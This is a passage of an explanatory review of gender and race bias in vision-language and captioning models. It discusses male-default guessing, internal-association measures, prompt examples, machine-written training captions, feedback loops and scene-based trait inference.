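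When the prompt was "Describe what this person is doing", three of the models used neutral words, such as "the person is arranging flowers", in nearly every answer. The fourth, LLaVA 1.6, stated a gender in about a quarter of its descriptions. It used male words for 80 per cent of delivery drivers and 57 per cent of cleaners. It used female words more often than male ones only for hairdressers and makeup artists.

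The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and required a one-word answer. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which each model answered "male", next to women's share of each occupation in the United States.

| Occupation | Women in the US (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA 1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
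| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Delivery driver | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chef | 26 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Waiter | 70 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Librarian | 85 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Cleaner | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
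| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

On average across the table, the models answered "male" for 80 per cent of the pictures, although men make up an average of 42 per cent of workers in these occupations. All four models answered "male" for at least 88 per cent of the pictures of hairdressers and at least 72 per cent of those of babysitters. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which every model mostly answered "female".

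The percentages count answers and don't show how confident the models were. A model that always assigned "male" a very slightly higher probability for a florist would score 100 in this table.

A forced guess is also not necessarily what a model would have written if nothing had held it back. LLaVA's open descriptions used a female word for 27 per cent of hairdressers and a male word for 8 per cent, yet its forced answer was "male" for 97 per cent. Something about the question pushed the answers towards "male". It may be that the question put "male" before "female", since a model may favour the first option it reads.

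The researchers also asked Qwen2-VL to list visible clues before guessing. For a construction worker, it mentioned the high-visibility jacket and the drill and answered "male". For a florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, but that the occupation is not specific to one gender. It again answered "male", although its reasoning did not support that answer. A model's written reasons may not match what determined its answer, but the example shows that the stereotype can appear in the text without deciding the guess.

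The most serious doubt is that the pictures may still show gender. Image generators tend to draw men, and a faceless figure can still have broad shoulders or short hair. Meister and colleagues' silhouette result shows how much a classifier can learn from an outline. The annotator removed figures with obvious signs of gender but could have missed subtle ones. If so, some of the "male" answers would be reasonable because the generator had drawn a man.

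Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated part of the study with real photographs and got similar results, but they used only construction workers and nurses, with ten images per condition, and the nurse set also included doctors. They did not test real photographs of hairdressers or babysitters, the occupations for which the male answers are most surprising. The four models are also much smaller than the leading commercial systems, which may behave differently.

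### A male default is not the same as a stereotype

A model that calls every snowboarder "man" may be following a stereotype about snowboarding, or it may call any unclear figure a man. Pictures of hairdressers whose gender is unclear can show which, because a model following stereotypes would call them "woman" and a model that defaults to male would call them "man".

When forced to choose a gender, the models mostly defaulted to male. Occupational stereotypes had a weaker influence, usually not enough to change the majority answer. On average, the models answered "male" for 95 per cent of the pictures in the five occupations where women are less than 30 per cent of the workforce, and for 65 per cent in the seven where women are more than 70 per cent.

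The stereotype doesn't explain the differences between occupations very well either. Every model answered "male" less often for pilots than for hairdressers or cleaners. Perhaps the pilots' uniforms or the way the generator drew their bodies affected the answers, but the study offers no explanation.

By contrast, the image generators tested in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) largely followed stereotypes about professions and favoured men when there was no clear stereotype. Men appeared in 93 per cent of the images for stereotypically male professions, 22.5 per cent for stereotypically female ones and 68 per cent for those without a clear stereotype. The comparison is loose, because an image generator receives the name of the profession as text and has to draw somebody, whereas a vision-language model has to recognise the occupation from a picture.

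The distinction affects which people a model mislabels. A model that follows stereotypes will describe male hairdressers as women and female pilots as men, while one that defaults to male will describe women as men in almost every occupation, including those in which nearly everyone is a woman.

Answering "male" by default can make a model much less accurate. Suppose 100 faceless hairdressers had the same gender mix as US hairdressers, with 92 women and 8 men, and a model answered "male" for 91 per cent of each group, roughly the average in the table. It would be wrong about 85 of them. A model that followed the stereotype and always answered "female" would be wrong only about the 8 men. Choosing the likelier gender explained the exaggeration in the umbrella example, but it can't explain these errors, because the models mostly chose the less likely one.

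It is still unclear why the models default to male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that the number of men in the training data fully explains it, since men don't dominate the material about every occupation in the study. They point to a well-documented human habit of assuming that an unspecified person is a man. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes two earlier studies that found something similar in related AI models. Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, applied the label "person" more readily to white and male faces. Ghosh and Caliskan found that the image generator Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men.

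One hypothesis is that people think of women specifically as women but treat men as people in general. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) tested a version of this on about 11 million images from the web. As the hypothesis predicts, pictures for concepts with male associations showed a wider variety of objects than pictures for concepts with female associations. A model that had learned this pattern might well describe a faceless worker as male, because the picture shows little more than a person in general. But the study did not test how models describe ambiguous figures, so the link to captioning is still a guess.

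### How LALS measures an internal association

A neutral caption doesn't show whether a model has internally associated a figure with one gender. To find out, Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), which uses the numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer. A vision-language model turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers called a visual token. These tokens pass through the layers of the language model along with the words of the prompt, and every layer revises them.

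The calculation starts with a set of gendered words, such as "woman", "mother" and "she" on one side and "man", "father" and "he" on the other. The researchers look up the model's own list of numbers for each word, then convert a visual token into the same format so that they can compare it with the words. They find the 20 gendered words closest to the token, count each female word as $+1$ and each male word as $-1$, and take the average:

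$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(t,\ell)} g_i$$

Here $t$ is the visual token, $\ell$ is the layer, $N_k(t,\ell)$ is the set of the $k=20$ closest words, and $g_i$ is the value of word $i$. If 14 of the words are female and 6 are male, the score is $(14-6)/20=0.4$, which leans female. The score for a whole image is the average over the 5 per cent of tokens with the strongest scores in either direction. Repeating the calculation at every layer shows how the association changes through the model.

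The researchers checked that the LALS score responds to gender in the picture. A kitchen with nobody in it scored close to zero. When they added a man or a woman, the tokens covering that person leaned towards the matching gender. Randomly swapping the gender labels of the words removed 98 per cent of the signal. They also trained a separate classifier on the visual tokens of people whose gender was clear and applied it to the ambiguous images. Its estimates correlated only moderately with LALS, at 0.52.

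### A female association that fades

For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male in the early layers and usually became more male in the later ones. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female, peaked about three-quarters of the way through the network and then weakened, but stayed female. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers also leaned female in the middle layers, but their scores fell sharply near the end, and several became male. For these occupations, the models' forced answers were mostly "male". In LLaVA, the scores fell less, moving towards zero without becoming male.

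*Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (Lan, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar late change using a different measure. Fairness scores, calculated at each layer of several models, peaked before the final layer and fell suddenly in it.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a one-way filter that preserves male associations and suppresses female ones. They add that no occupation leaned male internally but produced mostly female answers. This is weak evidence because only nurses and makeup artists got mostly female answers when the four models' results were combined, so only those two occupations could have shown that pattern.

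The timing also makes the filter a doubtful explanation of the answers. Models of this type produce the next word from the last text position, which at each layer reads the visual tokens as the previous layer left them. A collapse in the final layer therefore comes too late to affect the answer, and one that starts a few layers earlier can affect it only in those few layers. The female association could fade simply because the model has finished using the visual tokens. If so, the answer turned to "male" somewhere else, perhaps in the text positions, which LALS did not examine in this test.

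### Changing the signal

To find out what affects the score, the researchers changed the colour of one item of clothing and nothing else in the picture. In Qwen2-VL, a pink hat cut the male score of construction workers by about half, though the score still leaned male. Nurses' female score was more than twice as high in pink scrubs as in blue ones. Clothing colour is a stereotypical cue on the person, and a picture can contain such cues even when an annotator finds no sign of gender. The published colour results are LALS scores, so they don't show whether pink scrubs would also change a caption.

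A second experiment tested whether the internal association affects the answer. The researchers took the average of the female words' numbers, subtracted the average of the male words' numbers and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $d$ that points from male to female. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, where the female association was strongest, they removed that direction from every visual token $h$:

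$$h \leftarrow h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

The share of "female" answers fell from 65 to 30 per cent for nurses, from 60 to 40 for preschool teachers, from 50 to 40 for librarians and from 45 to 30 for pilots. It stayed at zero for firefighters. Each occupation had only 20 images, so the change for librarians comes from two pictures, but all four changes were in the same direction.

The operation removes movement along this direction towards both "male" and "female". With that evidence removed, the model's answers for nurses went from mostly "female" to mostly "male", whereas the answers of a model with no default should have moved closer to an even split. Its answers for firefighters didn't change at all, so they don't seem to have depended on male evidence along this direction. Both results fit a model that answers "male" unless the image contains clear enough evidence for "female".

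The researchers also added a female direction, calculated from pictures of visibly female and male people. They tested it on three occupations for which the models' internal representations leaned female but their answers were mostly male. In the middle layers of Qwen2-VL, strengthening the direction raised the share of "female" answers from about 22 to 100 per cent. LLaVA reached about 97 per cent before stronger changes began to garble its text. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

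Adding the female direction in the late layers had no effect either. This fits the idea that the model has largely finished using the visual tokens by then. But the test isn't conclusive, because activations in the late layers are several times larger, so the same addition changes them proportionally less.

### Image or language

Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL with its base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. The female association also faded late in the base model, but less sharply, so instruction training seems to have strengthened an existing pattern. This fits the open-ended results, in which the tuned models wrote neutral captions but still associated many figures with a gender internally.

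They also gave the model occupation names without images. For "nurse", "librarian" and "florist", the female association grew in the late layers, whereas it had shrunk with pictures. The researchers conclude that the associations in the image tests originate in the vision encoder, which turns the picture into tokens, and not in the language model. This disagrees with Hirota and colleagues, who attributed much of the bias in older captioning systems to the language model.

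The text-only test suggests that the model handles a picture of a nurse differently from the word "nurse". But the female association collapses late, in the language model's layers, after the vision encoder has finished, so the encoder may supply the association without causing it to disappear. The test also doesn't explain the male default, since a text prior about nurses could lean female while a prior about people in general leans male.

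Other studies that changed models internally reached conflicting conclusions. Weng, Gao and colleagues found in *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) that the image module contributed more to gender bias in their model's object predictions than the text module or the module that combines the two. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found the greatest sensitivity in the language layers in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026). They asked models whether a photograph contained, for example, a male nurse, then changed the gender in the question and swapped internal activity between the two versions. It isn't surprising that the language layers responded most, since the researchers changed a word and not the picture.

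All such experiments call for caution, because the layers that most affect a model's answer may not be the best places to reduce bias. In the same study, the researchers tested this in one model and found a correlation of only 0.33. Changing one of the most sensitive layers had almost no effect on bias. The direction that Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed from Qwen2-VL clearly influences its answers, but removing it is hardly a remedy, because it made the model more likely to call nurses male.

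A model's internal associations can matter even if its captions always use "person", because image search and ranking systems often compare pictures by a model's internal numbers, without generating any text. In a preliminary test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues looked for the clearly gendered photographs whose internal numbers were closest to those of each ambiguous worker. Women made up 70 to 80 per cent of the closest matches for florists and preschool teachers, but almost none of those for construction workers. A search engine built this way might therefore treat a faceless florist as a woman, although the same model outputs "male" when it has to guess. The researchers warn that their reference photographs showed women mostly in indoor service jobs and men mostly in outdoor physical work, so the matches may reflect the settings rather than the people.

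## How example captions and machine-written training captions shift gender errors

Captions of other photographs can also affect which gender word a model writes. Developers often put a few finished captions in the prompt to show a vision-language model the style they want. They also train models on machine-written captions, which are cheaper and more detailed than those from paid annotators. Neither kind of caption contains information about the person in the new photograph.

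### Examples in the prompt

In-context learning means putting examples in the prompt. The model's weights don't change, but its output distribution becomes $P(\hat y\mid S,I,p)$, where $S$ is a short list of other images with their captions, $I$ is the new image and $p$ is the instruction. The gender words in $S$ can therefore change the probabilities of "man" and "woman", as any preceding text can. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* that vision-language models often prioritize linguistic cues over visual evidence, so the examples could affect the caption even when the new photograph shows gender clearly.

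Xiang and colleagues tested this with six open models and up to eight examples. For captioning, they used photographs from COCO and the smaller Densely Captioned Images (DCI) collection. In a second task, the models were shown a person at work and continued a phrase such as "The doctor and" with "his" or "her". In a third, three of the models answered questions about a person, such as whether they were sitting or standing. The examples showed only men, only women, equal numbers of each, a random selection, or the pictures most similar to the one being tested. The researchers repeated every test with five different sets of examples, except when they used the most similar pictures.

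The table shows the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points. A negative number means a higher error rate for women. The pronoun columns cover pictures of one person.

| Model | Captions, no examples | Captions, 8 male examples | Captions, 8 female examples | Pronouns, no examples | Pronouns, 8 male examples | Pronouns, 8 female examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
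| Qwen-VL | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 | 2.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −27.5 | −8.7 | 27.2 |
| Idefics3 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −26.7 | 29.0 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.1 | −1.9 | 2.1 | 13.0 | −2.3 | 58.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 | −4.3 | −7.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.9 | −3.8 | 0.0 |

Without examples, the gaps for COCO captions were small, but some of the gaps in pronoun completion were far larger, especially in a harder version with two people in the picture, such as a doctor and a patient. In that version, MiniCPM's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, and Phi-3.5's was 36 points higher for men than for women. Like the forced guesses about faceless workers, pronoun completion allows no neutral answer, so it can reveal a preference that does not appear in captions.

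Xiang and colleagues warn against judging a model from one dataset or task, partly because three of the six models had gender gaps in opposite directions on COCO and DCI. Those reversals are weak evidence because DCI has only 119 test photographs of each gender, so the 0.84-point gap that all three models had there amounts to one photograph. The contrast between captions and pronouns is much stronger evidence for the warning.

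### Errors move to the other gender

MiniCPM's pronoun results show the clearest change. Without examples, the model chose "his" for 19 of the 69 women and made no errors on men. After eight female examples, it made no errors on women but chose "her" for 27 per cent of the men on average. The overall error rate stayed just under 14 per cent, so the change is visible only in the separate rates for women and men. The result depended heavily on the choice of examples, with a standard deviation of 15 points across the five sets.

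In the version with two people, Qwen-VL got the pronoun wrong for 86 per cent of women after eight male examples, choosing "his". After eight female examples, it recognised most of the same women and got the pronoun wrong for 10 per cent.

Xiang and colleagues say that single-gender examples push errors onto the other gender, whatever the model's original preference. MiniCPM doesn't quite fit, because male examples reduced its errors on women from 27.5 to 8.7 per cent. Eight random examples nearly closed the gap, so seeing any examples seems to have helped, perhaps by making the task clearer. Comparing male with female examples controls for this effect because the model sees the same number of examples each time. By that comparison, all six models shifted in the expected direction on pronouns.

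The shifts in captions were smaller. Phi-3.5 changed most, naming the wrong gender for about 24 of 1,065 women after male examples and 31 of 1,065 men after female ones. Without examples, it made one error. Qwen3-VL barely changed. On DCI, Phi-3.5 had no gender gap in errors without examples, but its error rate was 5.5 points higher for women than for men after male examples, and 9.1 points higher for men than for women after female ones. The COCO test set may understate the effect because it includes only people whose gender was clear enough for the captions and a separate set of human labels to agree. DCI had no second check. Neither test has separate results for people whose gender is hidden, such as the snowboarder in goggles, though the examples would probably matter most for them.

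Part of the change in Phi-3.5 came from using gender-neutral wording less often. Without examples, it mentioned gender in only 21 per cent of its COCO captions, so it had few chances to get gender wrong. With eight examples, it mentioned gender in about 90 per cent, whichever gender the examples showed. Every example caption contained a gender word, and the model apparently copied this along with the short COCO style, as its captions shrank from 21 words to about 10.

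Balanced examples can therefore keep the gap small and still raise the overall error rate. With four men and four women in the prompt, Phi-3.5's gap was below one point, but its overall error rate was 1.26 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent without examples. A developer who wants neutral captions when gender is unclear would probably need examples that use "person" in such cases, which the study did not test.

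The gender of the examples made almost no difference to answers about what people were doing. The questions about the new photographs used neutral words and the answers were words like "sitting", so neither required a gendered word. The effect appears when the model has to write a gendered word, and examples of one gender don't seem to make it worse at interpreting photographs of the other in general.

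### Similar examples and quality scores

Xiang and colleagues tested examples chosen to resemble the new photograph. They used CLIP, the model that matches images with text, to retrieve either the most similar pictures or the captions that best matched the new picture. The pool contained 538 photographs of men and 267 of women, so both methods mostly retrieved men. With eight retrieved examples, Phi-3.5's gap was about 2.3 points by either method, with more errors on women. That gap is slightly larger than with male-only examples, although the difference is within the variation between sets.

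When the researchers reduced the pool to 267 of each gender, the gap fell to 1.5 points with similar pictures and 1.3 with matching captions. Both were still larger than the 0.8 points Phi-3.5 had with equal numbers of men and women in the prompt. Qwen-VL and Idefics3 also did worse with retrieval from the balanced pool than with balanced examples. Balancing the pool doesn't guarantee that the examples retrieved for a particular picture will be balanced. For a new snowboarding photograph, retrieval will probably return other snowboarding photographs, most of which may still show men. This would put the association between snowboards and men into the prompt, even if the model had not learned it in training.

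Caption quality scores barely reflected these shifts. BLEU-4 measures overlap with human captions in sequences of up to four words, and CLIPScore uses CLIP to estimate how well a caption fits the image. Switching from eight male examples to eight female ones changed Phi-3.5's gender gap by four points, but changed BLEU-4 by only 0.6 and CLIPScore by 0.3.

BLEU-4 can rise because of the same change in style that makes more gender errors possible. Adding eight random examples to the prompt nearly doubled Phi-3.5's score, from 19 to 36, because its captions became more like COCO's. The share of captions with the wrong gender also rose, from 0.05 to 1.13 per cent, so a developer who chose the prompt by BLEU-4 would have picked the one that produced more gender errors.

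### Generated pictures as examples

Xiang and colleagues also tried replacing the photographs in the examples with pictures that two image generators, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, made from the original captions. They kept the captions unchanged. A developer can do this once in advance, without changing the model or choosing different examples.

The researchers tested four models with single-gender examples. Most then mentioned gender less often, which by itself reduces the chance of an error, so the researchers compared gender gaps only among captions that still used a gender word. The gap shrank in 24 of 32 comparisons, but usually by less than half a point. The largest improvement was for Phi-3.5 with eight female examples, from 2.5 points to 1.6 with FLUX.

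The evidence for this remedy is modest. Phi-3.5's gap with eight female examples had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across the five sets, more than the largest improvement. Looking only at captions with gender words also doesn't fully remove the effect of caution. If a model switches to "person" mainly in difficult pictures, the remaining captions describe easier ones, and their gap will shrink even if the model is no better at judging gender. That caution is still useful to someone who would otherwise hear the wrong gender, but it's unclear why artificial pictures would produce it, since the example captions still contained gender words.

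### Longer captions as training data

Examples in a prompt influence a model only while they are in the prompt, but machine-written captions in its training data have a lasting effect. Developers train on machine-written captions because human captions are short, and longer ones can teach a model more about each image. COCO captions average 11 words and leave out many of the objects in the picture.

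*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compares COCO's human captions with three kinds of enriched captions for the same photographs. For ShareGPT4V, GPT-4 Vision writes a caption of about 166 words from the image. For FuseCap, several vision models extract details, and ChatGPT combines them with the original caption. For CapsFusion, ChatGPT combines the original caption with one written by BLIP. Hirota also led the development of LIC, which measures how much more a model's captions reveal about gender than human captions do.

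The researchers first measured each set of training captions. They then trained a BLIP captioning model on each set and measured the captions it wrote for new COCO photographs. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the training captions and the second is for the model trained on them.

| Training captions | Gender error (%) | LIC | Captions mentioning an object that is not there (%) |
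|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, written by people | 0 → 3.1 | 0 → 5.5 | 0 → 4.7 |
| CapsFusion | 1.4 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 6.3 | 3.5 → 7.2 |
| FuseCap | 3.2 → 4.8 | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.2 → 13.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.5 → 3.4 | 17.4 → 14.3 | 20.7 → 21.5 |

The paper's main result is that models trained on enriched captions amplified gender bias by an average of 30.9 per cent and hallucination (mentions of objects that are not in the picture) by 59.5 per cent. The results varied widely between datasets. The gender bias score, LIC, fell with ShareGPT4V but rose more than fivefold with CapsFusion, from a starting point close to zero. A simple average of all the percentage changes in the published results gives about 91 per cent for gender bias and 55 per cent for hallucination, so the paper's averages depend on how one combines the scores.

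The model trained on human captions also amplified bias. Its gender error rose by 3.1 points from the training captions to the output, more than for any enriched set. But the human captions start at zero partly because the study measures the others against them, so it is more useful to compare the four trained models. Those trained on enriched captions had a gender error of 3.4 to 4.8 per cent, a fairly small increase over the 3.1 per cent for human captions. LIC differed much more, at 14.3 and 17.3 for the two most detailed sets and 5.5 for human captions.

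Some of this difference in LIC may come from length alone. A 150-word caption gives a classifier far more clues to a person's gender than an 11-word one, even if those clues are accurate descriptions of hair and clothes. LIC counts them as bias because the human captions left them out. LIC also rose with the number of objects mentioned, which Hirota and colleagues treat as evidence that descriptive captions are more biased, but length could also explain that rise.

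But length doesn't explain every problem, because 6.9 per cent of the objects the ShareGPT4V-trained model mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 3.1 per cent for the model trained on human captions. The rate at which ShareGPT4V captions mentioned a visible object also differed between pictures of men and pictures of women, by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 7 for human captions. The difference did not always follow a stereotype. For example, ShareGPT4V captions mentioned handbags more often when the handbags appeared with men, which resembles the human habit of pointing out what is unexpected.

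The captions for one photograph show how extra detail can introduce stereotyped content. The human caption describes a girl at a table with sandwiches and milk. The ShareGPT4V caption adds a "cozy kitchen" and a man on a couch in the background, then infers that a family is sharing a meal. The photograph shows no such man. The model had described a girl in a kitchen and went on to add things that often appear in stories about such scenes.

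A long caption has more sentences in which an early gender word or setting can influence the details. Once the model has described most of what is in the picture, it has to draw the next sentence largely from patterns in text. In FuseCap and CapsFusion, the language model that writes the final caption also works from other models' text, so it cannot check a doubtful "man" against the picture. Hirota and colleagues suggest biased language models and a lack of human review as causes, but they did not test either.

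### Do the errors feed back?

If people publish machine-written captions online and developers collect them as training data, each generation of models could learn to repeat the previous one's mistakes. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, simulated this process with imSitu, the collection of labelled activities in which cooking showed strong amplification. They started with 20,000 images labelled by people. In each round, they added 5,000 more, 80 per cent labelled by the latest model and the rest by people, then trained a new model on all the images.

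In the activities studied, women made up 60 to 80 per cent of the people, about 70 per cent overall. Before any feedback, the first model labelled 90 per cent of the people as women. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 97 per cent. It still reached 95 per cent when humans labelled half the new images. For activities with mostly men, the labels shifted towards men in the same way. Most of the exaggeration therefore came from ordinary amplification in the first model, and the feedback loop added several percentage points.

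Taori and Hashimoto also derived a limit on how far such a loop can drift:

$$\text{total amplification}\le\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Here $m$ is the number of new images that people label in each round, $k$ is the number that the model labels, and $\delta$ is the most by which a model exaggerates the bias in its training data. The limit assumes that $\delta$ does not grow with the dataset. If people label one image in five, a model that adds 1 point of bias can drift by at most 5 points, however many rounds follow. In the imSitu test, $\delta$ was about 20 points, so the formula allowed a drift of 100 points, which is too large a limit to be useful. A more accurate first model and a steady supply of human labels would both help limit the drift.

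The loop is more stable when a model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities. In a separate test with the language model GPT-2, Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, but from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, the method that *Show and Tell* used to find likely captions. But sampling gives more people the wrong gender word, as in the umbrella example.

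A loop could also erase evidence that gender was unclear. Suppose a developer takes the five human captions of the blurred motorcyclist and adds 20 machine-written captions of similar pictures, all with "man". The share of "man" rises from 60 to 92 per cent, and the next model is likely to write "person" much less often. A model that wrote "person" in all 20 captions would have the opposite effect, making neutral wording more common in the training data. The effect therefore depends on what current models write when gender is unclear, which varies a good deal.

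Training on generated pictures produced no clear trend in gender bias in two captioning models, even though image generators also reproduce stereotypes. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* tested this by replacing between 20 and 100 per cent of COCO's training photographs with Stable Diffusion pictures, using the original human captions both as prompts and as training captions. For ClipCap, the gender error was 5.0 per cent with only real photographs and 4.1 per cent with only generated ones. For the other model, a Transformer, it moved between 10.7 and 14.6 per cent without a consistent direction. In tests of image-text matching models, some biases grew and others shrank.

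The paper offers two possible reasons. COCO was already so unbalanced that biased pictures may have made little difference, and Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which could have weakened what the models learned about gender. Another possible reason is that generated pictures match their captions better than the original photographs did. When an annotator guessed "man" for a rider in goggles, the photograph did not support the word, but a picture generated from that caption is more likely to show a recognisable man. The results come from an older image generator and fairly small datasets, and newer generators that draw clear faces could behave differently.

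These experiments make it reasonable to suspect a feedback loop for gender errors in captions, but they do not demonstrate one. Taori and Hashimoto ran many rounds, but with activity labels instead of captions. Hirota and colleagues used machine-written captions, but stopped after training one model on each set. The study of generated pictures also covered a single generation and kept the human captions. A direct test would train several generations of captioning models, each on the previous generation's captions, and test them all on the same photographs, including some where the person's gender isn't visible.

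## Race, age and other traits inferred from a scene

A vision-language model might describe a man in a sparsely furnished room as poor because of the room or because of his skin colour. The first is a scene-to-group inference, in which the model uses the background as evidence of the group he belongs to, here an income class. The second is a group-to-trait inference, in which the model uses his apparent race as evidence of something else about him. The caption is the same in both cases. Most of the gender errors described so far are scene-to-group inferences, such as writing "man" because of a snowboard.

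Researchers can test for either inference by changing only one part of a picture. Let $f(s,g)$ be the salary a model guesses for a person of apparent group $g$ in scene $s$. Changing only the face measures $f(s,g_1)-f(s,g_2)$, while changing only the background measures $f(s_1,g)-f(s_2,g)$. The table shows invented guesses, in thousands of dollars, from three models.

| Model | Office, face A | Office, face B | Workshop, face A | Workshop, face B |
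|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Y | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Z | 90 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Model X relies entirely on the scene, so it would get a perfect score on a face test. Model Y relies entirely on the face, so it would pass a background test. Model Z gives face B a lower salary only in the office, so a face test that used only workshop photographs would not detect this.

### Race in captions

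Race is harder to test than gender because captions rarely name it, which leaves nothing to score as right or wrong. In their 2021 study of race in COCO, Zhao and colleagues estimated that annotators used a racial term for 0.54 per cent of people who appear Black and 0.03 per cent of those who appear white. When annotators did call someone white, the caption also mentioned a person of another race about a quarter of the time. This resembles the reporting bias that leads people to specify "male nurse".

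Only one of the six captioning models in the study, a Transformer, used racial or cultural terms for people or places, and in just 14 captions. For 10 of those images, no human caption contained such a term. The model's caption for an image of people watching a horse and carriage go by mentioned "a group of indians", and its caption for a farmers' market added a Mexican restaurant. Something in the scenes may have prompted these words, but the researchers did not test whether the model was responding to the scenes or to the people in them.

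To study the other captions, the researchers had workers grade each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), and then merged the grades into "lighter" and "darker". Skin colour is only a rough stand-in for race, and COCO has few darker-skinned people. Of the 15,762 images, 7 per cent are labelled "darker", and only 226 show darker-skinned women.

COCO's backgrounds contain little information about skin tone. When the people were covered, a classifier could tell images of lighter-skinned people from images of darker-skinned people with an AUC of only 55.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Meister and colleagues covered people in a similar way and got 79.6 per cent for gender. A model trained only on COCO therefore had far fewer background cues to race than to gender. This may not hold for current models, which learn from much larger collections.

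Zhao and colleagues also tested whether captions describe darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people differently in similar scenes. They paired each image of a darker-skinned person with one of a lighter-skinned person against a similar background, and kept the closest 40 per cent of pairs (876 images). They then trained classifiers to predict skin tone from the captions. Using 100 common words, excluding racial terms, the AUC was 61.8 per cent for human captions and between 62.8 and 68.0 for the six models. Using the captions' overall meaning, it was 68.9 per cent for human captions but 52 to 56 for the models.

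The models' captions therefore differed slightly in wording but hardly at all in meaning. For example, when one model wrote "road" instead of "street", the person pictured was more likely to be darker-skinned. The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that bias seems to be increasing in newer models. One older model scored 65.9 on wording, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the newer models' scores of 64.4 to 68.0 are not clearly higher.

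*Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* used the same skin-tone labels to compute LIC, which is based on how well a classifier can guess a person's group from captions. All nine models had positive scores, from 4.5 to 8.6, so skin tone was easier to guess from their captions than from human ones. The models' leakage averaged 33.7 for skin tone, compared with 47.0 for gender, on a scale where 25 means no bias.

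Although leakage was much lower for race, the average LIC score was nearly as high, at 6.8 compared with 7.9 for gender. The human score that LIC subtracts was only 26.0 to 27.6 for skin tone, barely above the no-bias level. Vocabulary alignment may partly explain this, since it would remove terms such as "Japanese" from the human captions and make them look more neutral than they are. The race test also had only 220 test images, a third as many as the gender test. Because Hirota and colleagues did not match the scenes, a positive score could reflect differences in the backgrounds as well as in how the models describe people.

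### The same person in different settings

Putting the same person in several scenes tests the effect of a scene more directly. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) gave six open models images of the same person against backgrounds that suggested different religions, countries or income levels, and asked the models to list the person's moral, ethical and political values. This combines two inferences, since a model may take a temple as a sign of someone's religion and then associate that religion with certain values.

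The setting changed some models' answers considerably. In Qwen3.6-27B's lists of ethical values, the share of words conveying warmth fell from 71 per cent for people in low-income settings to 43 per cent in high-income ones, while the share conveying competence rose from 24 to 31 per cent. The share conveying warmth was 93 per cent in a Christian church and 52 per cent in a Hindu temple. The people were the same in every setting, so their appearance can't explain these differences.

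Other models' answers varied mainly because their output is random. For LLaVA 1.6 and Molmo, at least 98 per cent of the apparent sensitivity to the setting also appeared when the researchers compared answers within a single setting. A test of background effects therefore needs repeated answers to the same picture as a control.

Howard and colleagues then compared the models' answers with the World Values Survey, in which people around the world report their own values. In the survey, people with lower incomes were more likely to support authority, for example by expressing confidence in the police or the army. All six models showed the opposite pattern, attributing more deference and order to people in richer settings. The comparison uses only three income levels, so the exact correlations (from −0.33 to −0.83) mean little, but the agreement between six models is stronger evidence. Even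 a model that matched the survey perfectly would reflect only what is common among people with a certain income, not the values of the person in the picture.

The effect of the setting also depended on the person's apparent race, as with model Z. The researchers scored how often a model ranked the three income levels in the same order as the survey, where chance would give 0.5. Gemma 3 scored 0.85 for Black people but 0.19 for Middle Eastern people. Three other models also scored below chance for Middle Eastern people. The researchers suggest that these models attribute faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern people whatever the setting. But ignoring the setting should usually give a score near 0.5, so this doesn't fully explain scores as low as 0.19.

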